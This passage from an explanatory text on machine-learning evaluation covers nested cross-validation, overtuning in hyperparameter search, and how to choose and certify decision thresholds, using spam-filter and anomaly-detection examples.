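5. Score that filter on the 100 messages in the outer fold.
6. Do the same for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

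The total is 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits, none of which produces the filter to deploy. To get that filter, the developer runs the tuning procedure once on all 500 messages, which takes another 5 × 20 + 1 = 101 fits. That makes 606 fits, six times as many as tuning alone, which is practical for a filter that trains in a second but not for a large neural network.

In nested cross-validation, every decision that depends on labels has to happen inside the inner loop. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) counts feature selection, thresholds and even the choice between families of models among these decisions. It adds that nested cross-validation can't repair wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or outer folds that share members of the same group. Software can automate much of this process. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, describes an R package that keeps all of a patient's records in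 one fold and tunes inside each outer fold.

The outer average estimates how well the whole tuning procedure works on about 400 messages, not how good one particular filter is, because the penalty strength may differ between the five rounds. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about ordinary cross-validation. If the strengths differ widely, there are probably too few data to determine the best one, though this does little harm if they all perform about equally well.

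Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removed the optimism. It gave an average error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids on pure noise, against a true 50.0%. It gave 35.3% for the support vector machine on data where ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, against a true 32.0%. They attribute the overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40 in the outer rounds. This can't explain the result on pure noise, where more data wouldn't help. A more likely reason is that their outer folds held one sample each, so the held-out sample's class was always outnumbered 20 to 19 in training. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found no deviation from chance on pure noise, at any sample size, with either nested cross-validation or a separate test set.

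The nested cross-validation estimate still has a large random error when data are scarce. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) says the method reduces inflation but increases variance. It is also difficult to put error bars on the estimate. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) compared three ways of computing an interval from nested cross-validation and found that the intervals ranged from too narrow to too wide.

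The outer score can also overstate performance if a developer reads it, changes the search space and runs the whole nested procedure again. To guard against this, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) developed its nested procedure on 2,121 people and kept another 2,121 for a single run after peer review.

Nested cross-validation sometimes changes the score little. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used small classifiers to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether a statement was correct. For the model Qwen2-7B, the score was 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 without it, where 1 is perfect. But the 0.910 came from a fixed setting rather than the winner of a search, so we can learn little about selection bias from this comparison.

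### Corrections that need no extra training

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, estimate the bias from scores that cross-validation has already produced. Let eₖ(θ) be the error rate of configuration θ on fold k, and θ̂ the configuration with the lowest error over all K folds. Their estimate is

bias = (1/K) Σₖ [eₖ(θ̂) − min over θ of eₖ(θ)]

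For each fold, the formula takes the overall winner's error rate and subtracts that of the configuration that did best on that fold. The average gap estimates how much picking the winner after seeing the results understates its error, so the developer adds it to the winner's cross-validation error. In one example, a tumour classifier tuned on 64 tissue samples had a cross-validation error of 4.7% and a test error of 8%. The correction added 2.7 points, raising the estimate to 7.4%. Over 100 repeats, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

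The correction can never be negative, and with small folds it can be far too large. In simulations with 40 samples of pure noise and ten folds, it raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's estimated error from 43.0% to 57.7%, which is further from the true 50% than the original estimate. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out an extreme case. With one sample per fold and many configurations, at least one configuration will probably get any given sample right, so the correction equals the winning configuration's error rate, and adding it doubles the estimate. An error rate of 70% would become 140%. They advise against using the correction.

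Their alternative repeats the selection many times using stored predictions. Cross-validation leaves a table with one row per example and one column per configuration, where each entry is a prediction made while that example was held out. The method draws as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so some rows are drawn more than once and about 37% are never drawn. It picks the best configuration on the drawn rows and scores it on the rows left out. The average score over 1,000 repetitions is the corrected estimate, and the spread of the scores gives a confidence interval.

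In their simulations, this estimate was on average 1.3 points more pessimistic than nested cross-validation, and 3.4 points more pessimistic in the worst case, which had 20 samples. It took about a tenth as much computing. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) develops a variant for software that tunes models automatically. The approach works only if a computer can replay the selection from the table. If a person looked at the errors and thought of a new configuration, the table doesn't show what that person would have tried after seeing different errors.

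### Ranking and reporting

The best validation score shouldn't be reported as an estimate of performance, but validation scores can still be used to rank configurations within one search, because most of the chance error from a shared validation set cancels out when scores are compared. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues against the extra cross-validation loop. The ranking can still be wrong when differences are small, and a long search can even replace a configuration with one that performs worse on new data, which is called overtuning.

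Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often a higher validation score meant a better model. Across five collections of datasets, he accepted every update that raised the validation score, then checked each one on separate data. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of these updates brought no improvement or made the model worse. The share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of up to half a point, but at most 4% for gains above two points.

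Ranking the winners of different searches is much less safe, because each winner's score contains its own selection bias. In another of Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations on pure noise, again with 40 samples, the lowest cross-validation error was 38.4% for shrunken centroids and 47.5% for a support vector machine. The true error of both was 50%, so the nine-point lead came entirely from selection bias. A developer choosing between two tuned methods should therefore compare them on data that neither search has used, or by nested cross-validation with the same outer folds.

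## Can more tuning select a worse model?

Selection bias makes the winner's validation score too high, but the winner may still be the best configuration tried. In that case, a test set corrects the score and the search has done no harm. Users get a worse model when the search drops a good configuration for one that was only lucky on the validation set. Nobody can tell this from the winner's test score, because the configurations that lost are never tested. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this outcome overtuning and looked for it in seven published collections of tuning runs.

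### Four measures on one search

Suppose the spam developer tries five configurations one after another, with these made-up results. In practice nobody knows the true error, though a very large test set gives a good estimate.

| Trial | Validation error | True error | Lowest validation error so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.4% | yes |
| 2 | 6.0% | 5.8% | yes |
| 3 | 6.4% | 5.2% | no |
| 4 | 5.5% | 6.2% | yes |
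| 5 | 5.9% | 6.5% | no |

Researchers call the configuration with the lowest validation error so far the incumbent. Trials 1, 2 and 4 each became the incumbent, and trial 4 is the final winner. The four measures are:

- **Meta-overfitting**, the winner's true error minus its validation error: 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7 points.
- **Overtuning**, the winner's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent: 6.2 − 5.8 = 0.4 points.
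- **Relative overtuning**, which divides overtuning by the largest improvement that any incumbent made on the first configuration: 0.4 / (7.4 − 5.8) = 0.25. The search lost a quarter of what it had gained.
- **Test regret**, the winner's true error minus the lowest true error of all the configurations tried: 6.2 − 5.2 = 1.0 point.

Trial 3 had the lowest true error of the five, but it counts only towards test regret because it never had the lowest validation error. Stopping after trial 2 would have avoided the overtuning. If trial 4 had a true error of 7.6%, relative overtuning would be 1.8 / 1.6, or about 1.1, and the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

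Meta-overfitting measures the inflated score, and the other three measure the worse choice. A search can have a lot of meta-overfitting and no overtuning, as long as the scores still rank the configurations correctly. Schneider and colleagues warn that overtuning is a poor way to compare tuning procedures, because it only compares a search with its own earlier choices. For example, a search that stops after one configuration has no overtuning, even if that configuration is bad.

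### How common is overtuning?

The seven collections cover many datasets and learning algorithms, and record validation and test scores for each configuration. All the runs were random searches, or grids that Schneider and colleagues could use to simulate one. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and another 10% lost less than a tenth of the gain from tuning. About 20% lost between a tenth and all of that gain. In the remaining 10%, the final choice performed the same as the first configuration or worse.

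These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent beat the first configuration by at least 0.001 on the test set (a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy). The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs. Relative overtuning divides by the improvement over the first configuration, so it is unstable or undefined when that improvement is close to zero. An excluded run could still have overtuning if the first configuration was the best incumbent and the search replaced it with a worse one.

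Overtuning varied a lot between collections. FCNet, LCBench and PD1, which all consist of neural-network runs, had very little. TabRepo and the data from an experiment on reshuffled splits had overtuning in more than half of their runs, and severe overtuning in more than 15%. This is partly because the reshuffling experiment deliberately used small datasets, with 500 to 5,000 examples for training and validation together, and often a single validation split. In TabRepo, overtuning was more common when the task was to choose between two classes than when it was to choose among several or predict a number.

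Even with these errors, validation scores are a better guide than chance. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compared ways of choosing among about 48 candidate models on a drug-absorption dataset. The median test error was 0.475 for models chosen by validation score, 0.519 for models chosen at random, and 0.445 for the candidate with the lowest test error. Choosing by validation score beat choosing at random in 15 of 20 runs.

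### What makes it more likely

The reshuffling data help separate the causes of overtuning, because the experiment covered every combination of ten datasets, three sizes, four learning algorithms, three metrics and four ways of validating. With ten repeats of each combination, that made 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds of any overtuning and another to its relative size when it occurred. The table converts both models' coefficients into multipliers, relative to a baseline of a linear model tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single 80/20 split.

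| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC as the metric | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss as the metric | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Small neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
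| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and more careful validation make overtuning both less frequent and smaller, which is consistent with noise in the validation score being the cause. The choice of metric also matters. ROC AUC is the probability that the model gives a random spam message a higher score than a random legitimate one, and log loss penalizes confident wrong predictions. Overtuning was more frequent but smaller with these two metrics than with accuracy. This is probably because accuracy on 100 validation examples moves in steps of a whole percentage point, so many configurations tie. The incumbent then changes less often, but each change can be a bigger mistake.

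XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. CatBoost's multiplier of 15 may partly reflect how little it gained from tuning, since a small gain makes any loss look large in relative terms. The neural network had the worst test regret, at 1.2 points above the linear model, compared with 0.7 for CatBoost and 0.4 for XGBoost. In two of the other collections, tree-based methods were among the most resistant to overtuning, and neural networks were more vulnerable.

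Longer searches had more overtuning, up to a point. In the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning rise by a factor of about 1.7 between 50 and 250 trials and hardly change after that. This doesn't mean that the model selected after 50 trials is usually better than the one selected after 250, because a longer search has more chances to find a good model as well as to replace it with a worse one.

Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more frequent but smaller. In searches of 250 trials for ROC AUC, the odds of overtuning were higher with two Bayesian programs than with random search, by 9% for HEBO and 21% for SMAC3. When overtuning occurred, its relative size was 26% smaller with HEBO and 23% smaller with SMAC3. HEBO also reduced final test regret by 0.2 points, while SMAC3 made no significant difference. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model in a Bayesian search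 smooths out some of the noise and guides the search to regions where most configurations do well.

*Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026) found the opposite for the amount of overtuning. Across 480 searches of 30 trials each, on four models with 2 to 33 million weights, Bayesian search ended with more overtuning than random search on both tasks. Average overtuning was tiny, though, at about 0.04 points on a task with 8,980 validation examples and 0.28 points on one with 1,257. Agbaria also notes that the data didn't meet the assumptions of the significance tests, so this is weak evidence against the larger analysis.

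### When the search learns from earlier scores

Unlike a random search, a Bayesian search uses earlier scores to choose which settings to try next, so it can move towards settings that fit the chance features of one validation set. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) distinguishes two sources of meta-overfitting. Selection-based overfitting comes from picking the best of many scores, and adaptive overfitting comes from using earlier scores to propose new configurations.

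To tell them apart, they ran each kind of search 100 times on each of 64 datasets, with 250 trials per search. For each trial number, they averaged the gap between validation and test performance over all the configurations proposed at that point, including those that never became the incumbent. Selection therefore can't directly inflate this average. It should stay near zero in a random search, and a steady rise in a Bayesian search is evidence of adaptation.

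On the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records and two classes, the average gap in the Bayesian search rose from about zero to 0.8 points of accuracy with a validation set of 500, and to 0.5 points with 10-fold cross-validation. The gap for the configuration finally selected was larger, at 2.2 and 1.3 points respectively, because it also includes the effect of selection. Across all 64 datasets, with a single validation set, the rise was statistically significant on 25 of 29 two-class problems and 16 of 19 problems with more classes, but only 3 of 16 regression problems.

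Adaptive overfitting also shrinks more slowly than selection-based overfitting as the validation set grows. With 100 validation examples on Adult, the winner's gap was 1.1 times as large for Bayesian search as for random search. With 5,000 examples, it was 3.3 times as large, though both gaps were much smaller. A big validation set therefore doesn't make the winning score of a Bayesian search safe to report.

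Bayesian search still found better models than random search. On Adult, validation accuracy kept rising after test accuracy had levelled off, so the later trials mostly wasted computing time. Trying to suppress the inflated score can lead to a worse model. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Schröder (2024) combined Bayesian search with Thresholdout, a method that limits what a search can learn from its validation data. This reduced meta-overfitting by 12%, but the chosen configurations performed 0.3% worse on new data.

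### A new split for every configuration

Tuning software normally scores every configuration on the same validation examples, so much of the chance error cancels out when they are compared. However, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* that drawing a new random split for each configuration often leads to a better final model.

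Suppose the validation messages in one split happen to favour filters with weak penalties. If every configuration is scored on that split, all the weak-penalty ones get the same undeserved advantage, and trying more configurations doesn't help. Using a new split for each configuration makes the advantage vary between them, so if there are many good configurations, at least one will probably get a favourable split and be selected. Nagler and colleagues describe this as hedging against the case where all the good configurations look bad at once.

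According to their theory, reshuffling an 80/20 split reduces the correlation between the errors of two configurations to a fifth of its value under a fixed split, because two random validation sets share on average only a fifth of their examples. With 5-fold cross-validation, reshuffling makes almost no difference in large samples, because every example serves as validation data exactly once for each configuration, however the folds are drawn. The theory also predicts that reshuffling does harm when the errors of different configurations are almost perfectly correlated. A fixed split then raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves their ranking intact, while reshuffling scrambles it. Reshuffling can't help much when one configuration is clearly better than the rest.

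In experiments with two-class tabular data and ROC AUC, a reshuffled single split did about as well as ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, with a fifth as many training runs per configuration. With log loss, reshuffling rarely helped and usually hurt on small datasets. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the random searches and found that reshuffling slightly increased overtuning over all settings combined. But for a single split with ROC AUC, it cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and reduced test regret by 0.6 points.

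In that setting, reshuffling increased meta-overfitting by 5.5 points. It led to a better choice but made the winning validation score much less trustworthy, because the highest of many scores is more inflated when their errors are less correlated. A developer who reshuffles should therefore use a test set, not the validation score, to estimate the winner's performance.

### What can a developer do about it?

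**Repeated cross-validation** has the best evidence. In the models of Schneider and colleagues, replacing a single split with 5-fold cross-validation reduced meta-overfitting by 2.0 points and test regret by 0.6 points. Repeating the cross-validation five times with different folds raised these reductions to 2.8 and 0.7 points. The repeated version takes 25 training runs per configuration instead of one, and the first five provide most of the benefit. Some programs save time by abandoning a configuration after a few poor folds.

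**The one-standard-error rule** picks the simplest configuration whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the five spam filters from the start were ordered from weakest to strongest penalty, the rule would pick the fourth. Its error of 5.1% is within one standard error (0.5 points) of the third filter's 4.8%, which was the lowest, and its stronger penalty makes it simpler. The rule guards against choosing a complicated model because of a lucky score.

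The rule needs an order from simple to complex. A penalty strength provides one, but a CatBoost search that varies several settings at once has no obvious order. The rule may also reject a real improvement, because the standard error of one score is usually larger than that of the difference between two scores on the same messages. A 1997 proposal by Ng chooses a configuration at a calculated percentile of the validation scores instead of the best one. According to Schneider and colleagues, it works well when the scores are noisy but tends to be too conservative when they aren't.

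**Stopping the search early** means trying fewer configurations, rather than training one network for less time. A rule by Makarova and colleagues determines when to end a Bayesian search by comparing the improvement still possible with the statistical error of the cross-validation score. Schneider and colleagues tried it with HEBO and 5-fold cross-validation. When overtuning occurred, its relative size was about 24% smaller, which they consider a small effect because overtuning was already mild in that setting. The clearer benefit is the computing time saved, though the search may stop before it finds a better configuration.

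**A separate selection set** is labelled data kept out of the search and used to choose among the leading candidates, as Wang and colleagues did with ten of their agent tasks. The final choice then doesn't depend on the scores that guided the search. When data are scarce, however, a selection set can take up much of the data needed for training. A developer with 500 e-mails might use 400 for training and 100 for validation, and a selection set of 100 would leave only 300 for training. A set that small also can't reliably separate good candidates. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis in which Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that a separate selection set led to worse models. The developer still needs a test set, because the selection set is also validation data.

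Developers of benchmarks can check for the problem because they have test scores for many configurations. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, flags any search that improves its validation score after the first 25 trials but ends with a worse test score. For other developers, the right remedy depends on how noisy their validation scores are. An abstract by Schröder and others in the 2026 workshop programme of COSEAL, a research group on algorithm selection and configuration, gives preliminary results from a large comparison. Some remedies worked with small datasets or a single validation split, but could lead to worse models where there was little overtuning to begin with.

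## How should a decision threshold be chosen, and when does the choice leak?

Choosing a decision threshold on the test set can add several points to the reported score when spam messages, machine faults or sick patients are few, though it barely changes the score when each class has thousands of examples. Developers often set the threshold last, and some use the test set because they have no other labelled data left. Tuning a single number also looks much less risky than searching over hundreds of configurations.

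### Three rules and sixteen messages

Lowering the spam filter's threshold catches more spam but loses more legitimate mail. In an example validation set of 16 messages, which is far too few for real use, the six spam messages score 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.45. Four of the ten legitimate messages score 0.81, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.31, and the other six score below 0.3.

| Threshold | Spam caught (of 6) | Legitimate mail lost (of 10) | Cost | F1 | False-positive rate |
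|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.73 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 0.80 | 30% |

The cost column assumes that losing a legitimate message is five times as bad as letting a spam message through. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, with recall, the share of spam that the filter flags:

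F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of spam messages caught, FP the number of legitimate messages lost and FN the number of spam messages missed. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages lost.

Minimizing the cost gives a threshold of 0.85, and maximizing F1 gives 0.40. Limiting the false-positive rate to 10% gives 0.60, the lowest threshold in the table that sends at most one legitimate message to the junk folder. The same filter junks three messages at 0.85, six at 0.60 and eight at 0.40.

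The cost rule is the best choice if somebody can say how bad each kind of mistake is. It doesn't need a search if the scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose flagging a legitimate message is five times as bad as letting spam through. For a message with spam probability p, the expected harm is 5(1 − p) from flagging it and p from letting it through, so the filter should flag it when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A limit on false positives makes more sense when people have to investigate every alarm and can handle only a limited number.

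F1 is popular for comparing systems, but it imposes a trade-off that nobody chose. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Roughly, this is because F1 is twice the number of spam messages flagged, divided by the number of spam messages plus the number of flagged messages. Flagging one more message with probability p of being spam adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1. In the table, the highest F1 is 0.86, so the best threshold is 0.43, which flags the same eight messages as 0.40.

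This threshold can never exceed 0.5, however much a lost job offer matters. It also depends on the other messages in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1, which the rule flags if every other item is less likely to be positive. If all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, and the item would need a probability of more than 1/3 to be flagged.

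When a classifier's scores carry no information about a class, labeling every example positive maximizes expected F1. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical abstracts and set thresholds to maximize the average F1 over all terms. Their system assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents.

### Calibration is a separate job

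The shortcuts for cost and F1 work only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the messages scoring 0.8 are spam. Raw scores often aren't. Probability calibration uses labelled examples to learn a conversion from scores to probabilities, and developers commonly use one of three methods:

- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a slope and an offset.
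- **Temperature scaling** divides the model's raw output by one number before turning it into a probability. A number above 1 makes the model less confident.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It can take almost any shape, so it overfits more easily.

On the 16 messages, isotonic regression would assign a probability of 0 to the eight lowest scores, 0.5 to the next two, 0.67 to the next three and 1 to the top three. It would therefore treat any future message scoring 0.88 or more as certain spam, based on only three messages.

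Calibration adjusts the scores so that they can be read as probabilities, and a threshold turns them into decisions. None of the three methods normally reverses the order of two messages, though isotonic regression can create ties. If the developer converts the threshold along with the scores, the decisions stay the same. Calibration lets the developer reset the threshold without another search when the relative harm of the two errors changes. If a lost message becomes 20 times as bad as a missed spam message, the threshold moves to 20/21, or about 0.95.

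Converting a mail filter's scores to probabilities and choosing a threshold both require labelled data outside the training and test sets. The filter separates its training messages better than new mail, so a conversion fitted to them would give overconfident probabilities on new mail. A conversion fitted to the test set would pick up chance features of those messages, making the calibration error measured there too low. One large validation set can serve both purposes. With a few hundred examples and isotonic regression, it is safer to fit the conversion on one part and choose the threshold on another.

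### Overfitting a single number

Suppose the developer wants to catch all the spam and puts the threshold just below 0.45, the lowest spam score. Recall on the validation set is then 100%. But a seventh spam message from the same source has a one-in-seven chance of scoring lower than the other six, so expected recall on new mail is about 86%. With 99 spam messages in the validation set instead of six, the same rule would miss about 1% of new spam, but adding legitimate messages wouldn't reduce the misses.

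Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose the cut-off for a diagnostic test and estimate its accuracy on the same patients. Sensitivity is their term for recall, and specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Leeflang and colleagues (2008) measured the effect of choosing the best-looking cut-off when the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. The estimates were about 90% in studies with 40 patients and about 86% in studies with 200. More robust ways of choosing the cut-off were less biased, but did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

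*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found a similar effect with real data from a nine-question survey. It drew many small studies from a large database, chose the best cut-off in each, and compared the apparent accuracy of those cut-offs with the accuracy of a fixed cut-off (a score of 8 or higher) in the full database.

| Participants | Sensitivity too high by | Specificity too high by |
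|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points |

Sensitivity depends only on the participants who have depression, and they are usually a minority in screening studies. This probably explains why sensitivity was much less reliable. The number of positive cases is therefore a better guide to the risk than the size of the dataset.

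Maximizing F1 is especially risky when positives are rare. Lipton and colleagues analysed a classifier whose scores are pure noise, where the right choice is to flag everything. If the top-scoring validation example is positive, flagging it alone gives a higher F1 on the validation data than flagging everything, as long as there are fewer than about 1/b² examples, where b is the share of positives (about 10,000 examples for b = 1%). In simulations with a million examples each, the threshold with the highest F1 went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as positives became rarer.

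### Best F1 in anomaly detection

Time-series anomaly detectors score every moment in a stream of measurements, such as a heart trace or the load on a server. Researchers usually train them without labels, so they often have no labelled validation data for setting a threshold. Instead, many try every threshold on the test labels and report the highest F1. This tunes the threshold on the test set, although the authors may never describe it as a choice.

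The practice is still common. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) and *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) both use it. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), the official code of the TSB-AD benchmark also reports the best F1 over all thresholds when the user doesn't supply one. *DQS* (2025) objects that using labels this way technically makes an "unsupervised" method supervised.

*Detecting the Undetectable* defends the practice as a fair way to compare the scores themselves, because a bad thresholding rule could make a good detector look poor. This argument has some merit. *VUS* (2025) agrees that setting thresholds automatically is almost impossible when comparing different kinds of detector on varied data, and argues for measures that don't depend on one threshold. But a user still needs a threshold. *FourStat* (Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that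 records whether any threshold would catch every anomaly without a false alarm, and notes that it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a threshold for real use.

A well-tuned automatic rule can score fairly close to the best threshold. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) reports a best F1 of 0.244 with a threshold chosen on test labels, against 0.218 for the best of 640 settings of an automatic rule. But those settings were compared on labelled evaluation data too, so 0.218 probably overestimates the F1 a new user would get.

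Many papers inflate the score further with point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any reading inside it. Suppose 10,000 readings contain one anomaly that lasts 1,000 readings. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random will almost certainly hit the anomaly at least once and get credit for all 1,000 readings, with only about 90 false alarms. Its F1 is about 0.96.

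*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by Kim and others, showed that this happens on real benchmarks. On SWaT, a dataset of sensor readings from a water-treatment system, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. About 12% of SWaT's readings are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every reading would also get about 0.216.

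Newer metrics mostly fix the problem with point adjustment, but researchers can still choose the best of several runs. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested random detectors on 250 series and counted how often they scored within 10% of the best of six real detectors. On affiliation-F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, a single random run did so on 11% of series, the best of three runs on more than 25%, and the best of 41 runs on 98%. On VUS-PR, which averages precision over many thresholds and recall levels, even the best of 41 runs did so on only 8% of series.

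A paper's code sometimes chooses the threshold differently from the way the paper describes. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine systems that detect intruders from computer activity logs. For one of them, MAGIC, the paper describes a threshold based on the false-positive rate on harmless activity, but the released code picks it from the test set's precision-recall curve. Moon and colleagues didn't measure how much this changes the result.

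### When is the best F1 acceptable?

The highest F1 over all thresholds is a legitimate diagnostic if a paper labels it as an upper bound and doesn't present it as the performance a user will get. *NV-Tesseract-AD*, for example, labels its best F1 an "analysis-only diagnostic". *ContraLog* (2026), a detector for computer logs, reports its main results at a threshold fixed in advance, the 95th percentile of the scores on normal training data. It separately reports the best F1 found using the test labels, which on one dataset is 83.94 at the 97.86th percentile.

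*CRAFTIIF* (2026) compares a detector's achieved F1 with the best possible F1 to find out why the detector fails. If the achieved F1 is far lower, the threshold is the problem. If even the best possible F1 is low, the scores don't separate anomalies from normal data, so changing the threshold won't help.

The achieved score and the oracle score must use the same scoring rule, or the oracle isn't a valid upper bound. On one dataset, *CRAFTIIF* reports an achieved F1 of 0.641 and an "oracle" F1 of 0.527, because only the achieved score included point adjustment. With adjustment, the oracle F1 was 0.887. Even a valid upper bound applies only to that test set, and choosing a separate threshold for each series inflates it further. With 250 series containing one anomaly each, that would mean fitting 250 thresholds to 250 anomalies.

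### How uncertain is a false-positive rate?

A developer who is willing to lose 1% of legitimate mail can score 1,000 legitimate validation messages and put the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The true false-positive rate then averages very close to 1%, but it varies with the messages in the validation set. For any classifier, if the messages are independent and no scores tie, the true rate for a threshold at the k-th highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

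| Legitimate validation messages | Threshold placed at | 95% range of the true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | the highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | the tenth-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | the hundredth-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A service with a million legitimate messages a day could therefore lose about 5,000 to 17,000 of them a day after setting its threshold on 1,000 messages. When negatives are scarce, a developer can fit a curve to the highest scores instead of relying on a single score. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* compares ten ways of setting cut-offs for antibody tests, including methods based on extreme value theory, and applies the resulting cut-offs to a separate dataset.

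Some systems use the highest validation score as the threshold, so their false-positive rate depends on the amount of validation data. With N validation scores, a new harmless item has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring above all of them. When Moon and colleagues discarded part of one detector's validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, even though the detector and its test scores did not change.

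To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, the developer with 1,000 messages has to use the fifth-highest score as the threshold instead of the tenth. The filter then loses about 0.5% of legitimate mail on average and misses more spam. With fewer than 299 legitimate messages, even the highest score can't give that level of confidence. For a 5% limit, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 independent negatives, and notes that meeting this minimum doesn't show how many real attacks the threshold will catch.

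The examples also have to be the units that matter to users, such as whole conversations. If a monitor checks 20 parts of a conversation and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless conversations will set it off. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds on complete records of an AI agent's work because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. It also warns that when a classifier gives whole-number scores, many examples can tie, so lowering the threshold by one step can push the false-positive rate past its target.

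### Methods with guarantees

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalizes the tenth-highest rule to other kinds of mistake. The developer defines a loss for each example, such as 1 for a lost legitimate message and 0 for a delivered one, and picks a limit α for the average loss. The method chooses the lowest threshold λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss on n validation examples and B is the largest possible loss. For 1,000 legitimate messages and a 1% limit, this allows nine lost messages, which again puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The added term B/(n + 1) covers the worst case for the next, unseen message.

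The guarantee requires that the loss have an upper limit and never increase as the threshold gets stricter. The validation examples and the new one must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from the same source. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that real data may not be exchangeable. Next month's spam, for example, may well differ from last month's.

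Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee is only an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it averages over the validation data as well as the new example. The developer's own threshold could therefore have a false-positive rate of 1.7% without contradicting the theorem.

Some measures also break the second condition. In the table of 16 messages, precision rises from 80% to 83% when the threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.60, then falls to 71% at 0.50. For losses that go up and down like this, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes replacing each loss with the worst one at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but can make the chosen threshold stricter than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead gives a guarantee for stable methods, meaning those whose choice hardly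 changes when one example is added or removed.

*Learn then Test* (2021) provides a stronger guarantee, that the true risk of the selected threshold is within the limit with a probability the developer chooses, such as 95%. The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its risk is too high. After a correction for the number of tests, any threshold for which the validation data reject that hypothesis is safe to use. The developer may then pick whichever of these catches the most spam on the same data.

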